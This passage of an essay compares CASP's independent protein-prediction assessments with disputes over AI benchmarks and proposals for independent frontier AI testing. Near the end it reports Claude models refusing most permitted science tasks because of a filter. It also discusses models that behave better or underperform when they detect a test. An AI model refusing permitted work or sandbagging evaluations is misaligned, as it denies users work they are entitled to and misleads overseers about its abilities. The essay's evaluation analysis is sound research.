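| ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games | ARC Prize Foundation | Developers | A program that scores the games |
| Anthropic's lattice cryptography results | Nobody | Anthropic | A panel of cryptographers |

### A competitor that owned the questions

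Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the problems, but the public learned this only in December, around the time OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported that it had achieved a record FrontierMath score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was involved.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role publicly. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the contributors about the sponsorship, and Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open with them.

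Epoch AI also defended itself in the comments on a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, saying that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. But a developer that has seen a test can gain from it without training on it, by trying several versions of a model on the problems and keeping the one that does best. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this.

The 50 reserved problems were meant as a further safeguard, but the forum user bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform* that the set did not yet exist when readers might have thought Epoch AI was already relying on it. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, and unlike CASP's predictors, it would face no deadline.

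Epoch AI later tested the released version of o3 and got about 10 percent, while OpenAI had announced roughly 25 percent. The two tests differed in the model version, computing power and set of problems, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but it does show that a score means little until someone else has run the test.

Epoch AI promised that in future it would disclose sponsors and their access to data from the start. For one of its newer tests, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, so no sponsor could have had the solutions. Each AI system could spend up to $300 on each problem and had to produce a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four systems solved none.

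### Private entries on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. They don't know which models wrote the answers, much as CASP's assessors don't know whose predictions they are judging. The operators turn the votes into a ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few developers could privately test several versions of a model before a release and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. By the calculation given for multiple entries in CASP, the best of 27 equally good versions would beat one equally good rival 27 times out of 28.

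Besides luck, access to data was an advantage. Google had received an estimated 19.2 percent of all the Arena's data, and OpenAI 20.4 percent. The data show what voters ask and which answers they like. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, even limited extra Arena data improved a model's results on a related test, ArenaHard, by up to 112 percent.

The Arena's operators replied that they had published information about pre-release testing since March 2024 and that all developers could submit models. They saw no sense in showing scores for models that the public could not use. They also objected to the 112 percent figure because on ArenaHard an AI model, rather than a person, picks the better answer.

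The last objection is fair, but the other two don't answer the main complaint. A rule that lets everyone enter privately still favors companies that can afford to build 27 versions. New votes after a release would gradually correct a lucky score, but the company would keep what it had learned about the voters. The operators could have published how many private versions were behind each released model without naming them.

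The critics had an interest too, because several worked at Cohere, which had models on the Arena. Readers can allow for this, as with the University of Reading's unofficial CASP ranking, if they know about it and can check the data.

### Two sets of graders at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that its AI model had scored 35 of the 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal.

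DeepMind had arranged for the contest's coordinators, the officials who settle the students' marks, to grade its answers by the same criteria. OpenAI recruited three former medallists, who graded each answer independently and had to agree on the mark. It also published the answers so that others could check them.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI's graders made a mistake, but its score of 35 points was exactly the gold threshold, so losing one point would have meant silver. The coordinators had an official marking guide that OpenAI's graders lacked. Thang Luong of DeepMind, OpenAI's rival, argued that nobody could claim a medal without being marked by that guide. The argument is sound despite the rivalry, because a competent mathematician can judge whether a proof is correct, but the number of points for a small gap depends on the contest's own rules.

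The companies also disagreed about the timing of their announcements. OpenAI announced its result two days before DeepMind did. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the contest's board had asked companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results. OpenAI said it had waited until after the closing ceremony, as an organizer had asked.

Neither set of graders could check how the companies had produced the answers. The contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organizers could not confirm how much computing power a company had used or whether people had helped the model. This matters less in CASP, where ordinary groups may use human help. But to verify a claim that an AI system solved a problem on its own, someone has to watch the system work.

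### Running the systems as well as marking them

First Proof tries to solve this problem. Its organizers, four mathematicians at American universities, collect research questions that contributors have answered but not published. They therefore resemble CASP's targets, except that a person knows the answer to each question from the start.

In the first round of First Proof, in February 2026, the organizers posted ten problems and gave everyone a week to try them. OpenAI used an unreleased model (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). No one formally graded the answers. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, some answers were nearly impossible to vet, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI.

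The organizers therefore ran the second round themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. They accepted only systems that used publicly available models. They copied each system's code to a fresh cloud computer, gave it the ten problems and collected the answers within 24 hours. Contributors had to promise not to work for AI companies from March to September. This rule is broader than CASP's ban, which applies only to assessors.

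Thirty mathematicians then served as referees, with two or three for each answer. They saw the systems only under random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. At least one system gave a passing answer for seven of the ten problems. The referees also noticed that several answers to one problem reused phrases and even labels from the contributor's earlier paper without citing it, which a mark for correctness would miss.

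For the third round, in October 2026, the referees scored correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. Correctness scores ran from –1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if its scores averaged at least 0.5. The next table uses the correctness results from *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

| System | Who entered it | Correct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | An academic team, using several companies' models | 9 |
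| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7 |
| MerLean | An academic team, using OpenAI's models | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | 3 |
| Humanize | A team using Kimi K3, a model anyone can download | 0 |

A system got zero for giving no answer and could lose points for a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one –1. A system with a probability p of being right can expect p – (1 – p), or 2p – 1, points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above one half. Siege declined five problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), so three of its five answers were correct. The count of correct answers gives Siege no credit for declining, although this saved the referees from reading proofs that might have been wrong.

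The headline count also leaves out quality and cost. First Proof (2026) reports that four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. But ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $36.

First Proof separates some roles less fully than CASP does. Its editorial board runs the systems, knows which system each animal code name stands for, and turns the referees' reports into a final verdict, whereas CASP's assessors finish their rankings before they learn the predictors' names. First Proof publishes the referees' reports, and in the second round it also published the editors' reasoning, so readers can see where a verdict differs from what the referees wrote.

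Competitors also help to pay for it. Anthropic and OpenAI made unrestricted donations, alongside public and charitable funders. In the second round, some of the companies' money went to the referees as modest research funding, but none went to the editors. Referees who don't know whose proof they are judging can't easily favor a donor, but the editors could, so there is good reason to have someone else match the animal names to the companies.

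Once the answers are public, anyone can use the problems to assess their own system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes one such test of a system called Ansatz. A second language model compared its results with the published answers but did not review the proofs. A good score on this test is weaker evidence than a good score from the referees, because a system can reach the right conclusion by a bad argument.

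### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. A program keeps the score, so the argument here was about how to connect the model to the games.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in the official ARC-AGI-3 test, where the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In July 2026, OpenAI objected in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that this discarded the private reasoning its models normally keep. OpenAI's products also summarize long conversations instead of cutting off the oldest part. ARC Prize answered that it used the same setup for everyone to keep the comparison fair, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

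Both sides were partly right, and ARC Prize now reports two scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best results as 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapted setup; the model scored 70.3 percent with the standard one.

The choice of setup can change which model comes first. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. But Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 79 percent on the standard setup, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The adapted score is more useful to a customer who will use a model with its maker's own tools, while the standard score is better for comparing what the models can do with the same help.

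ARC Prize handled the dispute much as CASP handles new measures. It added OpenAI's preferred test, kept the old one and labeled both. OpenAI influenced the rules by arguing in public, but ARC Prize still ran the verified tests. However, ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's setup carries from one turn to the next.

Five AI companies sponsor ARC Prize's work on the games. When ARC Prize announced the sponsors, it also set up an independent academic panel to audit how it verifies scores. CASP has no equivalent panel, though outsiders can check its published scores.

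### What a proof checker leaves to people

In mathematics, a computer can now do part of the judge's work. An author writes out a theorem and every step of its proof in a programming language called Lean, and a small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. The check is the same whether the author is a person, an AI system or a company with a financial interest in the result.

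Lean's kernel checks only the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, which may not be the theorem they announced. For example, it would accept a proof that every even prime above 2 is a perfect square. That statement is true but worthless, because no such primes exist. A real mistake of this kind might be deep in a definition, where few people would notice it.

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 percent of the results had a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains which tests to run first when an AI has written the code. A month after the release, nobody had run these tests systematically.

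The checking still seems to have helped. OpenAI had to retract three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof.

Checking proofs in Lean also doesn't show how many attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. OpenAI disclosed more in October. According to Leech and colleagues, it gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, or about 9 percent. But it released the prompts for only ten.

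Another of OpenAI's proofs had the clearest division of work between a computer and human judges. It concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use to describe the forces between the smallest particles. OpenAI proved that a quantum version of the theory exists, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Before releasing the proof, it asked five physicists, chaired by David Gross, to look after it.

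Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid. The committee spent its time on the harder question of what the theorem meant and whether it was the one OpenAI had announced. At first it wasn't quite, because the formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them. They also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on.

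Other scientists objected to the wait. In late October, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a group of mathematicians who saw no scientific reason for further delay, because OpenAI had said that the Lean proof was complete. The first release, on 10 November, was still missing a part, Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*.

On 25 November the committee released everything else it had, marked as unassessed. It thereby gave up the power to delay release, which OpenAI had given it and nobody else had approved. Douglas and colleagues still thought a short delay was useful because their check had found real problems. But they decided that the people who apply such a rule should not also write it, and that physicists should first discuss it openly.

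Lean plays roughly the same role for proofs as the Prediction Center does for protein models, handling the part of the assessment that needs no judgement. Lean does this more completely, because checking whether a proof is valid doesn't require weighting different scores. People still have to decide whether the theorem is the right one, who deserves credit and how much the result matters.

### Cryptographers judge an attack

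People sometimes need to know quickly how much an AI result matters. In November 2026, Anthropic's AI found a new attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, which protects messages using math problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST, the US standards agency, has based several standards on lattice cryptography, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because quantum computers should not be able to break it. A reader could easily have taken the news to mean that these new standards were useless.

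Anthropic gave the results to several cryptographers on 16 November. On 29 November, while rumors about broken encryption were spreading online, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported the launch of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Its 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity, published their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026) the next day.

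The proofs were in Lean, so the panel could focus on what they meant for people who use the standards. The attack's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n measures the size of each structured part of the lattice. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, this is 2⁶⁴ steps for n = 256 and 2⁸¹ for n = 512, whereas an attack that needed 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Increasing n therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

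But the constants are enormous. CIRG estimated that even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer. Older attacks need far fewer operations, but still far too many to be practical. The standards also keep n at 256 and become stronger by using more parts, so the slow growth in n doesn't directly apply to them.

CIRG advised organizations to continue moving to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the old systems far more easily. It also expected somebody to improve the attack and asked NIST to standardize more systems based on different mathematics. This advice depends on costs, the alternatives and a guess about future research, so a proof checker could not have produced it.

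One panel member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, had an interest in the outcome because he helped design the schemes behind both standards. Experts on lattices have often built something from them, just as experts on protein structure have often competed in CASP. NIST also assessed the findings and remained confident, but it was judging its own standards. CIRG's estimate is more useful than either group's reputation because other cryptographers can recalculate it from the published attack.

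CIRG also asked AI companies to report which systems they had tried and failed to break, and how much effort they had spent. A failed attack is evidence of a system's safety only if readers know how hard the attacker tried. Anthropic had already done some of this reporting when it said it had found no better attack on lattices without the special structure.

Outsiders can't yet judge another set of findings in this way. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported these to the US government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards. Secrecy makes sense while people still rely on the old systems, but until the details are published,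 the public can only rely on what the two companies and the government say.

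## Which parts of the arrangement could be used for frontier AI

Several groups have proposed testing AI in ways that resemble CASP. Most focus more on keeping the questions secret than on who chooses and pays the assessors. Secrecy is easier to copy because it mainly requires unpublished questions, whereas separating the roles requires companies to give up some control.

### Proposals for blind tests

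*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a supervised exam for AI models, in which every model answers the same secret questions in a sealed computing environment. A network of "validators" would write and review the questions, and would lose reputation for bad work. Before each round they would publish a hash of the questions and answers, a short code that changes if the text does, so that others could later check that nobody had swapped a question. After each round they would retire some questions and publish them. The design deals well with leaks and careless questions, but it doesn't rule out conflicts of interest, because a validator who writes excellent questions could still own shares in the company whose model does best on them.

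*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper by staff of the contest website Kaggle, argues that a fixed test loses its value once it is public. It answers the objection that a deadline shuts out good late entries by arguing that the timing is what makes competitions useful. Kaggle has an interest in holding contests, because it runs them, and in who wins them, because its owner, Google, makes frontier models.

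*Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) provides independent evidence that published answers are a problem. It checked 22 frontier models on 12 sets of molecular data, 264 combinations in all, for signs that a model was recalling published values instead of predicting them. It flagged 47 combinations, and 89 when the models reasoned for longer. Disguising the molecules reduced recall, but a quarter of the combinations were still flagged.

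Biologists have copied CASP more directly. Chen's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* describes the Virtual Cell Challenge, which the Arc Institute launched in June 2025. Competitors predict how human cells react when scientists silence a gene. The institute released results for 150 genes as training data, used 50 more for a public leaderboard and withheld 100 for the final ranking.

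*A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the winner of each blind challenge should organize the next one and not compete in it. This would share the work fairly in a field with dozens of research groups, but with only three or four frontier AI developers, it would put one company in charge of its rivals' test and exclude a large share of the participants each time.

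The proposal with the most political support comes from Demis Hassabis, whose company won CASP twice. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) calls for an American standards body modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees US stockbrokers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States. The body would initially write its tests in consultation with developers and later write secret tests independently.

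Hassabis does not mention CASP in his plan for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog. Under the plan, the board would include independent experts, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that they would be a majority. But unlike CASP, which is strict on both points, the plan doesn't specify who would judge the results or which ties would disqualify a judge.

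Critics have mostly objected to the funding and to the tests being voluntary at first. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving the brokers who pay for it. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", FINRA labeled none, although a consulting firm found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a clear plan for making the tests compulsory.

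### Submitting answers or submitting a system

CASP's predictors submit answers, which they may work out however they like. Entrants in Kaggle's RNA competition instead submitted their code, which then ran on RNA molecules the entrants had not seen.

| | Submitting answers | Submitting a system |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the questions? | Every competitor | Only the organizers |
| Can people help with an answer? | Yes | Not after handing in the code |
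| Whose computers do the work? | The competitors' | The organizers' |
| Can organizers reuse a question? | No | Yes, while it stays secret |
| What does a competitor give away? | Its answers | Its program |

The two kinds of test can support each other. According to CASP, its 2024 round and the Kaggle contest both showed that deep learning was usually no better than older methods at predicting RNA structures, and that both kinds of method failed badly when no similar structure was known. In CASP, a skilled team might have corrected a weak program's predictions by hand. Nobody could do that in the Kaggle contest, so the matching results make it more likely that the weakness lies in the methods. CASP planned to coordinate its 2026 RNA category with further Kaggle contests.

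Submitting a system is the better approach for frontier AI, because the public wants to know what the system can do without its makers' help. But developers guard their model weights and are unlikely to hand them over. Even the Virtual Cell Challenge made sharing model code voluntary to avoid deterring companies.

Most outsiders therefore reach a frontier model through the company's servers, which is a compromise between the two columns. The organizers control the procedure, but they have to send the company their questions and can't see whether it has switched to a stronger model for the test. Using each question only once removes most of the harm of disclosing it. To check for a switch, the organizers could hold back a few questions, put them to the public version later, and ask the company to explain any large drop in the score.

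A tester's independence also depends partly on who controls the computers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models, work that Singapore and Britain led. Among the African projects, teams that designed a test without controlling the computers, money and model access behind it had partial independence at most. A CASP for AI would therefore need good questions, its own computing center and guaranteed access to the models.

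### What each part of CASP assumes

**The bar on assessors competing** assumes that there are enough experts who haven't entered the competition themselves. In AI, the conflict of interest is more often financial. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that many experts hold shares in frontier developers and that excluding them all might leave too few auditors. It recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose any they own. This rule gives weak protection if a shareholder does the decisive analysis.

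For many tests, it would be better to choose assessors who are experts in the subject being tested rather than in AI. A chemist can judge a model's chemistry without knowing how anyone trained it, and plenty of chemists have no ties to an AI company. The shortage of independent assessors is harder to avoid in tests of deception or sabotage, where they have to understand the models themselves.

**Rotation** depends on newcomers being able to learn the job quickly. A new CASP assessor receives standard scores in a familiar format, but an evaluator inside an AI company has to learn tools that no other company uses. A permanent technical office could keep the test programs and records while the assessors changed. The few qualified teams could also swap assignments each year, so that none examined the same developer twice in a row.

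**Hiding competitors' names** from judges works best when there are many competitors and their answers look alike. With only three developers, a judge who guesses at random is right a third of the time. Judges may also recognize a model's writing style, as the doctors who rated chatbots' answers might have done.

Organizers can avoid much of the risk that judges will recognize a model by asking for answers without any prose. In *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ranked laboratory experiments by their expected results and submitted the ranking in a fixed file format. Even then, models from seven of the 13 setups sometimes got the format wrong, in five different ways, which could have helped a judge to recognize them. A short program put these files into the standard format without changing the rankings. For essays or proofs, organizers could give every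 answer a new code name, so that a judge who recognized a model in one answer would not automatically know which other answers it wrote.

**Separate calculation** requires a right answer. Moult told Chen that protein structure suited this kind of test partly because a prediction either matches the measured structure or doesn't.

Many questions about AI safety have no such answer, but organizers could create one for part of the problem. For example, they could plant a known flaw in a model and see which evaluators find it, although real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. A developer could also predict before release how often its monitors would catch the model breaking a particular rule during its first three months, and an outsider would then count the cases. This would test how well the developer understands its model, much as CASP checks predictors' estimates of their own accuracy.

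Agreement among AI models is a poor substitute for a right answer, because a panel of AI judges could agree and still be wrong. In the experiment by Tu and colleagues, the agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measured results.

**Full publication** assumes that the results won't help anyone do harm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a body testing frontier models would soon produce findings that are national security secrets. The body's early access to every company's models would also attract spies.

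This is a reason to withhold some findings, but not the rules of the test. An attacker would learn little from knowing who appoints the judges and what a company may redact, but outsiders need those facts to tell how independent a test is. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August.

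**Independent money** requires a funder with no stake in the result. The Council on Foreign Relations compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid for credit ratings of their own products before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that only neutral funders pay for defining what "safe" means, while AI companies pay for shared testing tools. This separation is stricter than CASP's after DeepMind's gift, and it seems workable because tools are less open to influence than definitions.

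### Problems that CASP mostly avoids

An AI model may recognize a test and behave better than usual, a problem that CASP avoids because a protein folds the same way whether or not anyone is testing a prediction. People also behave differently when inspected. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. Such behavior could invalidate a test of honesty, but it matters little in a test of scientific skill, where the developer wants the model to do its best anyway. The best remedy is to check records of the model's ordinary work as well, which requires the kind of access that embedded evaluators are beginning to get.

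New models also come out much more often than CASP rounds are held. Hassabis would allow up to 30 days for a review, whereas CASP17 took eight months from registration to the conference. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework under which the government's testing center would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline, so understaffing the center would be enough to make the requirement meaningless.

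A permanent stock of secret questions would let organizers test each model as it appeared. If they replaced a random quarter of the questions every three months, about 32 percent (0.75⁴) of the original questions would still be in use after a year, so they could compare new models with old ones. A leaked question would stay in use for a year on average. This only works if developers can't read the questions, so it suits models that run on the organizers' machines. If a model ran on a company's servers, organizers would need new questions for every test.

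Participation in CASP is also voluntary, but its predictors have less to lose from a bad result than frontier developers do. Organizers could name the developers that decline to take part and test their released models anyway. Only a law or a binding agreement would ensure that unreleased models are tested.

### Choosing evaluators without the developer

Raji and colleagues looked at 13 audit schemes, mostly American, in areas ranging from toys to nursing homes. Ten use outside auditors. In six of those ten, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and in the other four the regulator does the audit. Raji and colleagues warn that an outside audit may be no better than a company's own if the company picks the auditor, pays for the audit and decides what the auditor can see.

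They also cite evidence from outside the Gujarat experiment. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later. By this reasoning, a firm that advises an AI developer should not also assess it, yet Goodfire is due to do some advising and some assessing at OpenAI.

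Another study they cite attributed poor factory audits partly to managers who screened auditors' information and interviews. OpenAI's control over which employees its assessors may talk to creates a similar risk.

Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the work. They also want an oversight board that could discipline auditors, require auditor rotation and ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. They were writing about algorithms in general, including hiring software, but the recommendations don't depend on the type of system.

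Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* applies a similar idea to AI companies' most capable models. An independent nonprofit would select the assessors and pay them from a pooled fund. To qualify, a team would need good security and a record of finding flaws by attacking AI systems. The AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute ran at first, is a precedent for managing such money outside the companies.

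A fund that always chose the same team would replace the developer's favorite with its own. Drawing teams at random from a list of qualified ones would prevent this, as long as the list had enough teams for each subject. Developers would have to agree before the draw to accept its result. A developer could still object to a team on security grounds, but the replacement should come from the same list.

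### An illustration: a yearly science round

In this invented example, three developers, A, B and C, each enter one model in a yearly test of how well AI can predict the results of laboratory experiments. The format comes from Tu and colleagues, who built 16 of their tasks from unpublished experiments. The division of roles comes mostly from CASP.

| Role | Who holds it | Who pays | What they can't see |
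|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers | Five scientists chosen by national academies, with no income from or shares in A, B or C | Public research agencies | Which model is which, until the assessors have ranked them |
| Laboratories | Thirty university laboratories with unpublished results | Nobody; they donate results, as in CASP | Other laboratories' tasks, until publication |
| Competitors | A, B and C | Themselves | The tasks before the test, and the measured results until publication |
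| Test center | A university computing center | Equal fees from A, B and C, paid in advance | Nothing; it holds the list of names |
| Assessors | Six chemists, biologists and materials scientists, drawn by lot, for two rounds at most | Public research agencies | The models' names, until they have ranked them |
| Second team | Three scientists, drawn the same way | Public research agencies | The names and the first team's ranking |

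In January the organizers publish the scoring formula and a hash of the 120 tasks. In March the test center runs each of the three models three times on every task, all in the same week. The computers that run the models hold no measured results, and a separate machine scores the answers.

In a typical task, a model might rank four battery liquids by how well they conduct electricity. The score is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of liquids and d is the difference between a liquid's predicted and measured ranks. If the model swaps the middle two, Σd² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.

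The round needs this many tasks because chance has a large effect on small tests. Tu and colleagues could not reliably distinguish any two of their 13 setups on the 16 unpublished tasks. On their 100 public tasks, the gap between two settings of GPT-6 Astra had a standard deviation of about 0.27 across tasks. To stand out from chance, the average gap would have to exceed about 0.14 (2 × 0.27/√16) with 16 tasks, but only about 0.05 with 120. The gap between models from different companies probably varies more, so the thresholds for comparing them would be somewhat higher.

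Running the models would not cost much. In the most expensive setup that Tu and colleagues tested, a run cost about $66 on average. Even at that price, the round's 1,080 runs (3 × 3 × 120) would cost about $71,000. Staff would cost more, and so would the experiments if laboratories stopped donating them.

The organizers also have to decide in advance how to handle refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 percent of Tu and colleagues' public tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69 percent, because of a filter meant to stop biological misuse. These two models ranked last when every missing or invalid answer counted as –1, but Opus 5.5 ranked first when refusals were left out. Comparing only the tasks that every setup completed would have been fairer, but it left just 28 tasks, 20 of them in materials science. In the illustrated round, a biosafety expert checks the tasks beforehand, and the developers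 switch off the filter for the test center's account. The center reports any remaining refusals separately.

Assessors can still cancel a task if the laboratory's measurements turn out to be unreliable, and they still explain where the models fail. In Tu and colleagues' test, all 13 setups scored at least 0.89 on predicting how well a set of battery liquids conducted electricity, but none scored above 0.07 on predicting the range of voltages the same liquids could withstand. Averaging the two scores would hide this gap, which is the most useful finding.

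Organizers should not choose tasks based on one competitor's results. Tu and colleagues judged the difficulty of their public tasks mainly by GPT-6 Astra's scores, though they used no model's scores to choose the unpublished tasks. Wohnig and colleagues object to a similar practice in Humanity's Last Exam, a test whose makers kept questions that five chosen models had got wrong. Selecting questions this way put those five models at the same kind of disadvantage as AlphaFold3 under CASP17's rule of thumb for choosing targets.

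In June, after both teams have ranked the models, the test center reveals the names. The organizers publish the tasks, the measured results, every answer and score, and both teams' reports on the same day. A, B and C may add a reply but can't edit or delay anything.

The round would still have weaknesses. The tasks pass through the developers' servers, so a company could in theory have its staff help with the answers. Running everything in one week would make this harder, and because no tasks are reused, a company that read them would gain no advantage the next year. With only three competitors, one withdrawal would also spoil the comparison. But the organizers would need only the powers that CASP already has, and a group of universities could start the test with models that are already on sale.

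### The same round for dangerous capabilities

Suppose the organizers want to know how much each model could help someone make a biological weapon. The filter that was a nuisance in the science round is now a serious obstacle. With the filter on, the test measures how well the safeguards work, which is useful, but not what the model could do if someone got around them. If the filter is turned off, the test center holds a dangerous system and needs much tighter security than a university normally has.

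Assessors would also have no measured answers to compare against, because no responsible laboratory will make a weapon to test whether a model's instructions work. They would have to use harmless substitutes, such as a similar procedure with a safe microbe, and then judge how far the result applies to the dangerous procedure. Two honest teams could disagree about that, so a second team is more important here than in the science round.

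The developers' incentives change as well. In CASP and the science round, every competitor tries to score as high as possible. Here a low score helps the company release its model, so it has little reason to supply the best tools or the most helpful version. A model might also perform below its ability, without the developer's involvement, if it detects that it is being tested. The test center would have to try hard to bring out the model's full ability and record the time and money it spent doing so.

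A ranking is also of little use, because if every model tested could seriously help an attacker, it hardly matters which is the least dangerous. The organizers need to set a threshold before the test, and someone with legal authority has to decide what happens to a model that crosses it. CASP's assessors have never had to make such a decision. The test also has to happen before the company releases the model, and preferably before its own staff use it widely, so a fixed yearly date would not work.

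CASP's practice of publishing every question and answer is the part that most clearly would not work for frontier AI, because both could help an attacker. Academics drawn by lot would need security clearance before they could join the assessment. A government institute would be a more suitable host than a university, although governments have their own interests in which companies succeed.

Some parts of CASP's arrangement would still work for testing frontier AI. Somebody other than the developer could choose and pay the assessors, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company. Graders could judge written answers without knowing which model produced them. The institute could publish the threshold, the verdict, how much effort went into reaching it, and a list of what the company had refused to provide. It could also publish a hash of the secret questions, so that a second cleared team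 could later confirm that nobody had changed them after seeing the results.
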